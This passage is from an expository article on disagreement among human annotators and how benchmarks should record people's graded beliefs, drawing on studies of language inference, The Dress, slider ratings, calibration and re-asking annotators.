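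A system can predict the split of answers correctly in Task A and still be wrong about every annotator in Task B. In one item from the language inference data, the first sentence is "yeah i can believe that" and the second is "I agree with what you said." Annotators 1 and 4 judged that the second follows from the first, while 2 and 3 chose neutral. A system that predicted the reverse for all four would still produce the correct 50–50 split. Task A is enough for someone who only wants to know how divided readers are, whereas Task B also tests whether a system has learned how particular people tend to read.

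The top three teams got their best results by predicting each annotator's answers and then combining them into a distribution. How much this helped depended on the dataset. The irony dataset had 506 annotators, and the best system got 28.9% of their individual answers wrong, only slightly better than the 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. The paraphrase dataset had the same four annotators throughout, and the best system cut the average error from 0.362 to 0.080, where zero is perfect. Part of that advantage came from the annotators' written explanations, which the irony dataset did not include. Every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system could predict the answers of new annotators.

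Systems trained directly on distributions sometimes predict them better than systems trained on individual annotators' answers. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) compared the approaches on a task where annotators decide how two pieces of text are connected when no word such as "because" makes the connection explicit. Systems trained on distributions were best at predicting distributions. Systems trained on individuals were best at predicting individuals, but became less effective at predicting distributions as the number of possible answers grew. Systems trained on single labels predicted distributions poorly, which fits what Nie and colleagues had found with older models.

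### Why test a language model against a population?

Ying and colleagues also base an argument on how language models are trained and used. Developers train these models on text by a great many people, with objectives that reward matching the patterns of the whole collection. If 70 of 100 writers continue a sentence one way and 30 another, a model that predicts the next word does best, on average, by giving the two continuations probabilities of 70% and 30%. Developers also often intend their models for use across whole populations. Ying and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare such models with the answers of many people, on language understanding and social reasoning as well as on moral and political values.

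How a model learned does not by itself determine how it should be scored. Students who learn arithmetic from classmates' homework should still be marked on whether their answers are right, even if the homework is full of mistakes. Ying and colleagues accept this for tasks such as proving theorems, and their recommendation is for benchmarks meant to show whether a system is human-like. Some people also write far more than others, so a model could match its training text well and still not match the share of people who give each answer in a survey. This is a reason to compare the model's answers with those of real people instead of assuming that training has made them match.

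Beyond matching the overall shares, they ask researchers to draw about as many answers from the model as they have from people, and to check the spread as well as the average. A model that gives the same middling answer a hundred times might have the right mean, but its answers would lack the variation found among a hundred people. If human answers form two separate peaks, the model should also be able to explain how each peak arises and how the peaks on related questions are connected.

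They also want researchers to test the model on subgroups. The overall share of people who give an answer is a weighted average:

overall share = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × share of the group giving that answer)

For the tied Brexit tweets, each group made up half of the annotators. All of the immigrants saw hate and none of the control group did, so the overall share was ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. A model that predicts 50% for both groups gets the overall share right but is off by 50 percentage points for each group. Asking the model to answer as a member of each group in turn would expose the error.

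Ying and colleagues apply the same reasoning to individuals, whose answers to related questions tend to be correlated. If 50 people answer yes to two questions and another 50 answer no to both, a model that says yes half the time to each question, independently, matches the group's share of yes answers on both. But if researchers treat each pair of the model's answers as one simulated person, about half of these simulated people will say yes to one question and no to the other, which nobody in the real group did. Ying and colleagues would instead have the model answer consistently as one person at a time, and build the population distribution by averaging over many such people.

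## The case for recording each person's graded belief

Vote shares cannot show whether people disagree with each other or are each unsure, as in the earlier example of the two rooms. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) argue that researchers should therefore ask each person for probabilities instead of a single choice.

Even a large sample of votes can hide people's doubt. If everyone believed A was 70% likely and B 30%, and picked an answer at random with those odds, the share of votes for A would approach 70% as the sample grew. But people usually choose the answer they think is most likely, so this group would vote unanimously for A. Ying and colleagues also reject the assumption of a shared belief, since individuals and groups often differ in what they believe.

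### The Dress

The photograph known as The Dress spread on social media in February 2015. The dress itself was blue and black. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to name its two colours in their own words, in *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*. Of these, 57% described it as blue and black, 30% as white and gold, and 11% as blue and brown.

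*Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* (Wallisch, 2017) reports 13,417 responses to two online surveys about what people saw when they first looked at the photograph. White and gold was the most common answer, at 59% in one survey and 56% in the other. Only about 1% of people in either survey said that the colours were switching or ambiguous. The studies disagree about which answer is more common, but a 56% share for white and gold does not mean that a typical viewer was 56% sure of it.

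The usual explanation is that the brain allows for the colour of the light when it judges the colour of an object, and this photograph gives conflicting clues about the light. Viewers whose brains assume bluish daylight discount the blue and see white and gold, while those whose brains assume yellowish lamplight see blue and black. In Wallisch's surveys, people who believed that the dress was in shadow, where light is bluer, were more likely to see white and gold. Viewers don't feel that they are guessing. Witzel and colleagues (2017) write in *The most reasonable explanation of the dress* that perception feels like direct access to the world, so people are shocked when others see different colours.

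People can also be sure of what they see and later see something else. When Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested 28 people after three to five days, only three described the dress differently. But 45% of participants who already knew the photograph said its colours had switched at some point since they first saw it. Finding out whether an answer lasts therefore requires asking the same person again, because a confidence rating records only how sure they are at the time.

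How researchers ask the question affects how divided people appear. Scientific American's *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other* describes an experiment at the University of Southern California in which students matched the dress to colour patches without naming the colours. Their matches were spread along a continuum, but when the same students named the colours, they gave two main answers. The University of Bradford's *Experts from Bradford and Giessen add some colour to the dress debate* also reports a continuous range of matches, from light blue to dark blue. However, Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found three clusters in their much larger set of colour matches, so the division is probably not just a product of the colour names. Researchers needed colour matches as well as names to investigate this.

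### Ways of asking

A single slider between two poles suits a question with two opposite answers, such as whether a remark is ironic. Each person makes one movement, and researchers can still turn the rating into a vote by checking which side of the midpoint it falls on. A slider suits questions with an intermediate category less well. One benchmark that Ying and colleagues studied classes remarks as unsupportive, neutral or supportive. To compare slider ratings with its answer key, they counted 1–33 as unsupportive, 34–66 as neutral and 67–100 as supportive. Ratings of 66 and 67 therefore count as different answers, although the people who gave them hardly disagree.

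When the options are not opposites, each one needs its own slider, as in the question about Robin's missed flight. Separate sliders let people accept several options or reject them all. In another Social IQA question, Jan searches the house because she is scared a robber could be there, and the question is why she did this. The options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure". Most respondents in Ying and colleagues' survey rated all three as highly likely, which is reasonable because the reasons are compatible.

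Sliders become tedious when there are many options. Collins and colleagues instead asked people to name the most probable option, and a second if they had one in mind, and to give each a probability from 0 to 100. People also marked any options they considered definitely wrong. This works for the ten categories of CIFAR-10, but Collins and colleagues doubt that anyone would mark every impossible category in a dataset with hundreds or thousands.

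Researchers can also add a separate confidence rating to any of these formats. Ying and colleagues asked for one after every slider, on a scale from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident).

### Probability ratings for inference

Researchers have already collected probability ratings for natural language inference. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) took 61,597 sentence pairs from SNLI and asked online workers how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Pairs with the same original label received very different ratings. The table shows four second sentences that SNLI pairs with "A man is singing into a microphone" and labels neutral.

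| Second sentence | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

A three-way vote could not easily have produced this ordering. Readers who all think the man is probably, but not certainly, on stage should all choose neutral, and they should choose neutral for the national anthem too.

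The slider had 10,000 steps, and its position x determined the probability through an S-shaped formula:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − 5000)))

The number β controls how much of the slider covers probabilities close to 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues wanted fine distinctions there because people are more sensitive to the difference between 0% and 1% than to the difference between 50% and 51%. But the formula can produce more precise probabilities than anyone actually has in mind. For example, when workers judged whether a race car sitting in the pits was going fast, their average answer was below one in three million.

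To test whether the ratings were useful, the researchers trained the language model BERT to predict them. Training on about 55,000 rated pairs gave a correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings of new pairs. For comparison, they also trained it on roughly 500,000 pairs with ordinary labels, replacing each label with the average rating for its category (0.93 for "follows", 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction). This gave a correlation of only 0.50, despite nine times as many examples. Using both sets gave 0.66.

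Chen and colleagues collected only two or three ratings per pair and averaged them into one number, so a middling score could mean that the raters were unsure or that they disagreed. They aimed to measure how likely an inference is, which they distinguished from work on disagreement between readers. Their study sets a precedent for asking people to give probabilities, but a benchmark of human belief would also have to keep each person's rating.

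### Six people's probabilities against fifty-one votes

Collins and colleagues kept the ratings separate and tested how few people they needed. They recruited 248 people to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of them chosen because people had disagreed about them in CIFAR-10H. About six people rated each image, compared with about 51 votes per image in CIFAR-10H.

The two probabilities a person typed in did not always add up to 100%. Suppose someone gives 70% to truck and 20% to automobile. The missing 10% could be split equally among the other eight categories, at 1.25% each. If the person has ruled out all of those but ship and aeroplane, these two could instead get 5% each. Collins and colleagues preferred the second method, which uses the ruled-out options. They also held back a small amount of probability when a person put all 100% on their top choices but did not rule out every other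 category. They set this amount by checking which value worked best in training, so it did not come from the annotators.

The researchers then trained three neural network designs on about 7,000 images, changing only the labels of 900 of them. They measured how badly each network's probabilities fitted the CIFAR-10H vote shares for 3,000 other images, so lower scores were better. The average score was 2.03 with the ordinary key, 1.33 with 51 people's votes and 1.37 with six people's probabilities. When the networks were trained on one randomly chosen person's label at a time instead of the average, the scores were 1.29 for votes and 1.28 for probabilities. Six people's probabilities did about as well as 51 people's votes, even though the test used vote shares.

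Graded labels had a clearer advantage when only one person labelled each image. One person's probabilities can show that a truck looks somewhat like a car, which a single vote can't. Networks trained on these probabilities did much better than those trained on single votes on images altered to fool the network. Collins and colleagues suggest that graded labels could help in fields such as medicine, where qualified annotators are hard to recruit.

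The method needs fewer people but not necessarily less time. The median annotator spent 32 seconds on an image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a vote. Six annotators therefore needed 192 seconds per image in total, about twice the 92 seconds that 51 voters needed. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear advantage once annotation time is taken into account.

In another test, they discarded the probabilities and gave equal weight to the two options each person thought most likely. The misfit rose from 1.28 to 1.30, well within the margin of error. They estimate that naming two options would take six people about 77 seconds per image, less time than collecting the 51 votes. For training image classifiers, much of the benefit may come from asking for a second choice. That would not be enough for a benchmark of belief, since someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 95%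 sure could name the same two options.

The second choices contained knowledge that a vote would have missed. Annotators put the correct category first about 84% of the time and in their top two 92% of the time. So in about 8% of cases, a vote would have recorded only a mistake, even though the annotator's second choice was correct.

These probabilities may not reflect only people's own beliefs, because Collins and colleagues asked them to consider how 100 other workers might respond. Earlier research had found that this makes answers more representative. But a person who is certain that an image shows a frog might give "frog" only 70% because others could take it for a cat. A benchmark meant to record people's own beliefs should ask about other people in a separate question, if at all.

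### Degree and doubt on the same slider

Participants in Ying and colleagues' study used a slider to rate the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" from definitely unsupportive to definitely supportive. Suppose Ana and Ben both choose 70. Ana is sure that the remark is fairly supportive. Ben suspects that it is very supportive but can't tell without knowing what came before, so he moves the slider back towards the middle. His rating therefore mixes his view of the remark with his uncertainty about it, while Ana's reflects only how supportive she thinks the remark is.

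The midpoint is even harder to interpret, because it could come from someone who is sure the remark is neutral, has no idea, or did not want to think about it.

If Ana and Ben both give a rating of 70, a separate question about confidence might get an answer of 95 from Ana and 20 from Ben. A model that answers 70 with high confidence would match Ana but not Ben. Ying and colleagues found that people often reported high confidence in ratings near the middle of the scale, so such ratings do not always express doubt.

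Whether a rating could mix degree with doubt depends on the question. A remark can be more or less supportive, and a person can be more or less to blame. But the man with the microphone is either on a stage or not, so a rating of 84% for that sentence expresses only doubt. Such questions can use a probability scale without a second slider, as long as the instructions make clear that the number is a probability.

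Researchers can tell from Ben's confidence rating of 20 that he is unsure of his 70, but not whether he thinks the right rating could be as low as 40 or no lower than 60. To find out, they would need to ask him for a range, or for a small histogram in which he spreads his belief over the whole scale. Collins and colleagues mention histograms as an alternative to their own format. Each additional question takes time, so researchers may want to reserve histograms for a few items.

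The instructions also have to specify what the confidence rating refers to. Karlsson and Allwood (2016), in *What Is the Correct Answer about The Dress' Colors?*, asked 186 people which colours they saw in the photograph and, separately, which answer was correct. Of the 66 people who had seen the photograph before and saw white and gold, 28 said the correct answer was blue and black. Across all participants, 41% said there was no correct answer. Someone can be certain of seeing white and gold and equally certain that the dress is blue, so a single question about confidence would be ambiguous for that person.

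### Turning ratings into a distribution

The simplest way to turn slider ratings into a belief distribution is to divide each one by the person's total:

qᵢₖ = rᵢₖ / (sum of person i's ratings)

Here rᵢₖ is person i's rating of option k, and qᵢₖ is the inferred share of that person's belief in the option. Averaging qᵢₖ over everyone gives the group's distribution. Ordinary vote shares are the special case in which each person puts 100% on one option.

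Another method adds up everyone's raw ratings for each option, then divides by the grand total. The two methods can produce different favourites. Suppose three people rate options A, B and C as follows.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 180 |
| Person 2 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Person 3 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 150 |
| **Divide within each person, then average** | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.15 | |
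| **Add raw ratings, then divide** | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.14 | |
| **Votes for the highest-rated option** | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | |

Dividing each rating by that person's total turns the three rows into (0.50, 0.44, 0.06), (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.60, 0.20), and option A has the highest average. Adding the raw ratings instead gives 180 for A, 190 for B and 60 for C, so B has the highest total.

The results differ because adding raw ratings gives more weight to people who move their sliders further to the right. Person 1 supplies 180 of the 430 points, so has 42% of the influence. Person 2 favours A most strongly but has only 23% because they use low numbers. Dividing each person's ratings by their total before adding them gives everyone equal weight, which is usually what a survey of people's beliefs should do.

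Votes also put A first, but they make its lead look much larger.

Dividing has a weakness of its own. It treats a rating of 30 as support, even on a scale where 50 is neutral and 30 means mild disagreement. Person 3 leaned against both A and C, yet the calculation gives each of them a fifth of that person's belief. A common alternative, called softmax, reduces the share of low-rated options:

qᵢₖ = exp(rᵢₖ / T) / (sum of exp(rᵢⱼ / T) over all options j)

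With T = 20, person 3's distribution becomes (0.05, 0.91, 0.05), and the group average is 0.48 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.05 for C. A smaller T shifts probability towards the highest-rated option. As T approaches zero, the group average approaches the vote shares, and a very large T makes all the options nearly equal. The ratings don't determine T, so benchmark designers who use softmax have to justify their choice and check whether other values would change the ranking of models.

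Both formulas discard the overall level of a person's ratings. Someone who rates the options (90, 90, 90) and someone who rates them (10, 10, 10) both end up with one-third on each. If exactly one option can be true, this loss may be acceptable, since neither person has a preference and both sets of ratings need correcting anyway. But in the question about Jan, a rating of 90 for every option means all three reasons apply, while 10 for every option means none does. After division, both people would look as if they were guessing.

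When options are compatible, researchers can avoid the problem by treating each option as a separate question. The ratings (90, 90, 90) then stay unchanged, and a model has to match three levels of agreement that need not add up to 100. Before collecting ratings, benchmark makers should decide whether the options exclude each other, because the instructions should tell people whether to judge the options separately or divide their belief among them.

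### People who use the scale differently

Collins and colleagues warn that "50%" may mean different things to different annotators. Some people use the whole slider and others stay near the middle. Dividing each person's ratings by their total corrects for someone whose ratings are all, say, half as high as another person's, but not for someone who uses only a narrow part of the slider.

A standard remedy is to standardise each person's ratings. Take the person's average rating m and standard deviation s over all the questions, and replace each rating r with

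z = (r − m) / s

Suppose Kim rates three statements 40, 50 and 60, and Lee rates them 10, 50 and 90. Standardising each person's ratings gives both of them −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This is an improvement if Kim just avoids the ends of sliders, but if Kim has weaker opinions than Lee, it removes the difference that graded ratings were meant to capture. We can't tell which is the case from the ratings alone. Standardising also works poorly when people rate different questions, since someone who received mostly supportive remarks should have a higher average. The standardised ratings are also no longer probabilities, because some are negative.

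A milder correction removes only a person's tendency to rate everything high or low. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a statistical model that separates this tendency from the differences between items:

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + error

Subtracting the estimated rater effect would move all of a person's ratings up or down by the same amount and leave their range alone.

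Li, Zhao and colleagues used the model to study the effect of the rating scale. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on each. The average human and average model ratings agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, even though the human and model panels were each highly consistent on every scale. The best scale also varied between types of task. The study shows that a model's apparent similarity to people can change with the rating scale, so comparisons between models need to use the same one. It is not strong evidence for using 0–5 everywhere, because the twelve human raters came from one narrow group.

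Researchers can prevent some of these differences while collecting the data. Chen and colleagues gave workers example pairs with suggested probabilities, then showed them five pairs at a time and asked them to adjust each rating in light of the other four. The examples may help people use the slider more consistently, but they may also pull people's judgments towards the researchers' own.

Written explanations are another way to tell differences in how people use a rating scale from differences in opinion. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate how much information was missing from answers to questions about news articles (none, minor, major or all) and to explain their choice. In one case, some workers pointed to the same omission but disagreed about whether it was minor or major. A fixed conversion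 that gives 70 points for "minor" and 30 for "major" would turn this difference in wording into a 40-point gap.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the article, the worker's rating and explanation, and a scoring guide. The guide took off 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for a major gap. GPT-4 then scored each judgment from 0 to 100. Three experts rescored 145 judgments with the same guide, and GPT-4's scores were closer to theirs than the fixed conversion's were. Agreement among the workers stayed about the same, so the method had not pushed everyone towards one opinion.

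This approach suits tasks like the one Wadhwa and colleagues chose, where they assume annotators can identify an underlying right answer. It is harder to justify for moral or social judgments, because the scoring guide would have to say how much each reason should count. The approach also makes a language model's interpretation of the explanations part of the human data. In a benchmark for language models, this could favour models that interpret explanations in a similar way. People could do the rescoring instead, at greater cost.

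### Does it matter that people are poorly calibrated?

People are well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely are true about 80% of the time. Psychologists have found many biases in people's probability judgments, and some researchers conclude that these judgments are not worth collecting. Ying and colleagues reply that these biases are part of what a test of human-like behaviour should measure.

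Suppose people are 90% sure of their answers to one type of question but are right 70% of the time. A system that forecasts whether those answers are correct should output 70%, but a model meant to resemble these people should output 90%. Correcting the human data to 70% would therefore make the test less accurate. Replacing the probabilities with votes would not remove the bias. Collins and colleagues point out that forcing an unsure person to choose one label discards all of that person's doubt.

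The reply does not apply to every use of soft labels. A hospital that trains a system on doctors' probabilities for a diagnosis wants to know how likely the disease is, and overconfident doctors could make the system overconfident. Researchers in that case have good reason to compare the doctors' probabilities with what later happened and adjust them.

Unstable answers are a more serious problem for a benchmark of belief. If the same person would answer 70 on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, neither number is a good record of what that person thinks. Collins and colleagues showed each participant two images twice and found no significant change in the answers, but both showings were in the same session. Chen and colleagues collected three new ratings for each of about 3,000 sentence pairs, from workers who had not seen those pairs before. The new averages correlated at 0.70 with the old ones. Some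 of the difference between the two sets is real disagreement between people and some is noise, and separating them would require asking the same people again.

A biased belief can also be hard to distinguish from an odd use of the slider. In pilot studies, Chen and colleagues noticed that people chose much lower probabilities for some events that were only slightly less likely than not, so they used different values of β for the lower and upper halves of the scale. This adjustment brought the numbers closer to people's beliefs if they had merely moved the slider too far, but it replaced their judgment with the researchers' if they really thought the events were very unlikely. Publishing the raw slider positions alongside the converted probabilities would let others test both interpretations.

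## Whether disagreement with the key is error or real difference

Someone who disagrees with an answer key may have misread the question, found its wording unclear or filled a gap in the story differently, or may simply hold another view. A record of everyone's answers preserves the disagreement but doesn't explain it. Benchmark designers need to know the reason because a misreading should be treated differently from a minority view.

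### How often people choose the published key

Ying and colleagues measured how often people disagree with the keys of existing benchmarks. For the February 2025 version of their paper, they drew 30 questions at random from each of ten tasks and recruited 240 people through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants. Each person answered the 30 questions from one task, so each question received about 24 answers. The later revision reports 2,685 answers from 117 participants on nine of the ten tasks and adds the confidence ratings described earlier.

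In the first version, an average of 63.5% of participants agreed with the key. On 80 of the 300 questions (26.7%), fewer than half did. Participants placed 57.7% of their slider ratings between 20 and 80, although most keys correspond to 0 or 100. In the revision, agreement averaged 69.7% across the nine tasks.

| Task | Options | Agreement, February 2025 | Agreement, revision | Answers per question, revision |
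|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 90.3% | 88% | 10 |
| BigToM (what a character will believe or do) | 2 | 78.5% | 82% | 9.5 |
| Dark humour | 2 | 70.4% | 73% | 22 |
| Social IQA | 3 | 68.6% | 68% | 6 |
| Irony | 2 | 68.0% | 73% | 9 |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 66.2% | 72% | 11 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 62.7% | 73% | 7 |
| Film dialogue (same speaker or not) | 2 | 58.4% | not included | |
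| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 39.9% | 53% | 4 |
| Social support | 3 | 32.1% | 45% | 11 |

Agreement of 39.9% on the four-option stories is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but agreement of 58.4% on the two-option film dialogues is close to the expected 50%.

Dropping the film dialogues explains little of the revision's higher average. Without them, the first version's average would be only 64.1%. About half of the remaining rise comes from two tasks, the ambiguous stories and social support.

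The remark about "discussing her art", which Ana and Ben rated in the earlier example, comes from the social support task. Participants rated it 69.4 on average, in the supportive third of the scale, but the key is "unsupportive". Their ratings varied a good deal (standard deviation 21.6), but a model that marked the remark as supportive would still agree with most people and lose the point.

### Weak points in the comparison

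The last column of the table gives the revision's average number of answers per question, calculated from 30 questions per task. Each ambiguous story got about four answers, so agreement on a single story is mostly limited to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The revision can give a rough average for that task, but it can't reliably show how people split on any one story. The February version is better for that because it has about 24 answers per question.

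In the revision, Ying and colleagues also wrongly write that agreement with the key on social support, at 45%, fell below chance, which they list as 50%. The task has three options, so chance is 33% by the paper's own rule (one divided by the number of options), and people agreed with the key more often than guessing would predict. In the February version, agreement was slightly below chance, at 32.1% against 33.3%.

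Some disagreement probably arose because participants saw remarks without the conversations they came from. Another social support item reads "It's been five days, no answer, I'll delete Jmabel", and the key is "neutral". The writer is probably addressing someone called Jmabel and planning to delete something else. Without the earlier messages or a comma before the name, a reader could take the remark as a threat to delete Jmabel.

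Other questions are faulty in ways that context wouldn't fix. One of the ambiguous stories asks why Xiao Guang waves at his friend, but all four options explain why he laughs. Most participants in the February version disagreed with all four. The scoring method still counted each person's highest-rated option as their answer, so even someone who rejected all four could be counted as agreeing or disagreeing with the key.

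Careless participants would lower agreement too. The ethics questions put a limit on how much carelessness can explain, because Ying and colleagues assigned people to tasks at random. In the February version, agreement on these questions was 90.3%, and guessing would have produced 43.9%. If every departure from the key came from random clicking, the share of random answers would be

(100 − 90.3) / (100 − 43.9) ≈ 17%

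The same share of random clicking would reduce agreement on a two-option task from 100% to about 91%. Agreement on the two-option tasks was between 58% and 79%. Harder questions may cause more honest mistakes, but random clicking alone does not plausibly explain the gap.

Ying and colleagues compared people's answers with answer keys but did not score any AI model. Their results are evidence that some keys are poor guides to what people think, but don't show whether models answer like people, since a model could disagree with both the key and the participants.

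In the revision, people who answered at both ends of the scale often reported high confidence on the questions that divided participants most sharply. Ying and colleagues conclude that this disagreement reflects structured differences in interpretation, not noise. High confidence suggests that participants weren't guessing, but they could still be mistaken.

In one BigToM question, a fisherman called Kofi believes his net is in good condition. Monkeys tear it while he is away from his boat, and he doesn't see them do it. Will he buy repair equipment or go fishing? The key is "go fishing", but answers in the February version formed two clusters. Some people who chose the equipment may have forgotten that Kofi doesn't know about the damage. Others may have assumed that he would notice the tear when he got back to the boat. Only the first group made a mistake, since the second added a reasonable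 detail, but people in either group could be very sure of their answer.

### Whether new people produce the same split

If people disagreed only because of random slips around one shared judgment, their ratings should not form two groups that reappear among new people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with sentence pairs from five language-inference datasets. For each of 500 pairs, they asked 50 people to rate the second sentence on a slider from definitely false to definitely true, given the first. After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They standardised each person's ratings within each batch.

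Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then compared two descriptions of the ratings for each pair. In the first, everyone shares one underlying judgment, and their ratings scatter around it in a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

rating ~ N(μ, σ²)

In the second, the ratings can come from several bell curves with different centres:

rating ~ w₁N(μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(μ₂, σ₂²) + ...

Each weight w is the share of ratings in that cluster. A description with more clusters can always be made to fit the ratings it was built from, so the researchers set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted both descriptions to the rest, and checked which one made the ten unseen ratings more probable. A cluster that appeared by chance in the fitted ratings should not help predict the unseen ones.

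When the procedure used extra clusters, they usually helped. A second cluster had a weight above 0.2 in about 20% of pairs, and few pairs had three substantial clusters. In one case, raters split over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, and in another, over whether a person who "confessed that" something happened must be telling the truth. As with the parachute item in ChaosNLI, more raters would not have settled such questions.

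Most pairs, however, showed consensus around one value. This favours a single answer for most questions, provided the answer can be a position on a scale.

A recurring split does not prove that both groups are right. If a trick in a question always fools a fifth of readers, their wrong answers will form a cluster too, and a new sample of readers will reproduce it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's test separates recurring disagreement from random scatter, but researchers have to look at people's reasons to find out whether a recurring answer is a mistake.

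### Asking people to reconsider

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had annotators explain their answers and later judge whether the explanations made sense. They took 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, where people were already known to disagree. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. The procedure had two rounds:

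1. Each annotator gave every item one or more labels (follows, neutral or contradicts) and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, the annotators saw all the explanations for each item without names, including their own. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgments in total.

The researchers counted a label as an error if every annotator who had given it no longer accepted their own explanation for it. An unpopular label was therefore not an error if even one of those annotators still accepted their explanation, whereas Dawid and Skene's error model treats any label that differs from the inferred truth as a mistake.

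One annotator made an obvious slip on an item about Jesuits in Asia. In the first sentence, people made little effort to convert local inhabitants, despite the Jesuit presence there. In the second, the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. The annotator labelled this both "contradicts" and "follows", and justified "follows" by writing that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with the item. In the second round, all four annotators rejected this explanation, including the one who had written it.

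A harder case concerns the price of newspaper preprints. In the first sentence, the price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and in the second, it can be as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradicts" because the text mentions cents and not dollars, but later rejected that explanation, presumably because a low minimum does not rule out a high maximum. Under the study's definition, that rejection makes the label an error, although two of the other annotators accepted the explanation and a vote among the others would have kept the label.

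Annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations, but 37.6% of the items had at least one label that counted as an error. When the researchers removed these errors, the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, which left much of the variation in place. The items were chosen for disagreement over their labels, so both figures would probably be lower on ordinary items.

Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after this step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It reached 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The second increase is weak evidence of better labels, because removing whatever the other annotators reject will tend to raise agreement whether or not those annotators are right. This problem is clearest for neutral labels. Of the 153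 neutral explanations that failed at least one of the two checks, 92 failed only the check by the other annotators, and the people who wrote them still thought they made sense.

The second round may also have changed people's minds. Annotators judged their own explanations after reading everyone else's, and a good argument could have persuaded someone to give up a view they had really held. The method would then count their original label as an error, just like a label chosen by accident. Asking the original question again, without showing any explanations, would better distinguish accidental labels from views that people really held.

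Some simple algebra shows what re-asking can reveal. Suppose a share d of people really hold a different view from the key. Suppose also that everyone has the same probability s of slipping and giving the answer they don't intend on a two-option question, independently each time. Then

share who disagree the first time = d(1 − s) + (1 − d)s

share who disagree both times = d(1 − s)² + (1 − d)s²

The table gives three situations in which a single survey would find the same result, 30% disagreement.

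| Situation | d | s | Disagree the first time | Of these, disagree again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips only | 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |
| Different views only | 0.30 | 0 | 30% | 100% |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.10 | 30% | 70% |

In the third situation, about 13% of the people who first agreed with the key would disagree the second time. Researchers can find these changes only if they re-ask people who matched the key as well as those who didn't. They should also wait long enough between rounds for people to forget their first answers, because people who remember them may repeat them to be consistent.

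### Mistakes that people repeat

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, re-asked people questions about everyday events. The main group of 142 participants answered two-option questions drawn from a set of 433 and were right 71% of the time. They did well when an action had the expected effect, such as soup on a stove getting warmer after Ali turns the stove on. When the soup was on a table instead, most people still answered that turning on the stove would make it warmer, although the key is "colder".

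Compass directions were also difficult. If a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, the painting is still north of him. Accuracy on these questions was 50% for nearby objects, no better than guessing, but 61% for distant places such as cities.

A separate group answered the questions and then, later in the same session, retried the ones they had missed. Scores on the two attempts had a correlation of 0.60, and Studdiford and Lupyan report that a wrong first answer multiplied the odds of a wrong second one by 3.84. They conclude that random guessing cannot fully explain the errors.

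The repeat figures need caution. The comparison requires second answers to questions people first got right, but the described procedure re-asks only the ones they missed. The size of the group is also unclear, since the results section gives 70 people and the methods section 49. Participants also gave both answers in one session, so some may have remembered their first choice.

Better evidence that the errors are systematic, and not the result of careless clicking, comes from another 175 people, who answered sets of questions differing by a single word. They were fairly accurate when the food on the table was stew, near chance when it was rice, and usually wrong when it was broth, although the key was the same for all three.

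Language models had trouble with many of the same questions as people. Across the eleven question categories, human accuracy correlated at 0.84 with the scores of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The match was looser for individual questions, where the model accounted for 28% of the variation in human accuracy. Studdiford and Lupyan's abstract mentions 25 models, while their appendix lists 46. The models most similar to people were not the most accurate. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the participants, but their errors were less like human errors.

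The researchers also considered whether some participants might have been AI systems posing as people, which would have made the similarity meaningless. They found no separate group of participants whose answers closely matched a model's. They collected the main data in January 2025, before AI agents that can fill in surveys became common.

People can therefore persistently disagree with the key and still be wrong. Ali's painting is to the north no matter how many people answer otherwise or how often they repeat that answer. The soup question is less clear-cut, because "colder" assumes that the soup starts out hot. In conversation, people rarely mention a stove unless it matters, so some participants may have assumed that the soup was meant to be on it. Rewriting the question to specify the soup's starting temperature and that the stove is across the room would show how many of the errors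 came from the wording.

### Habits that last across questions

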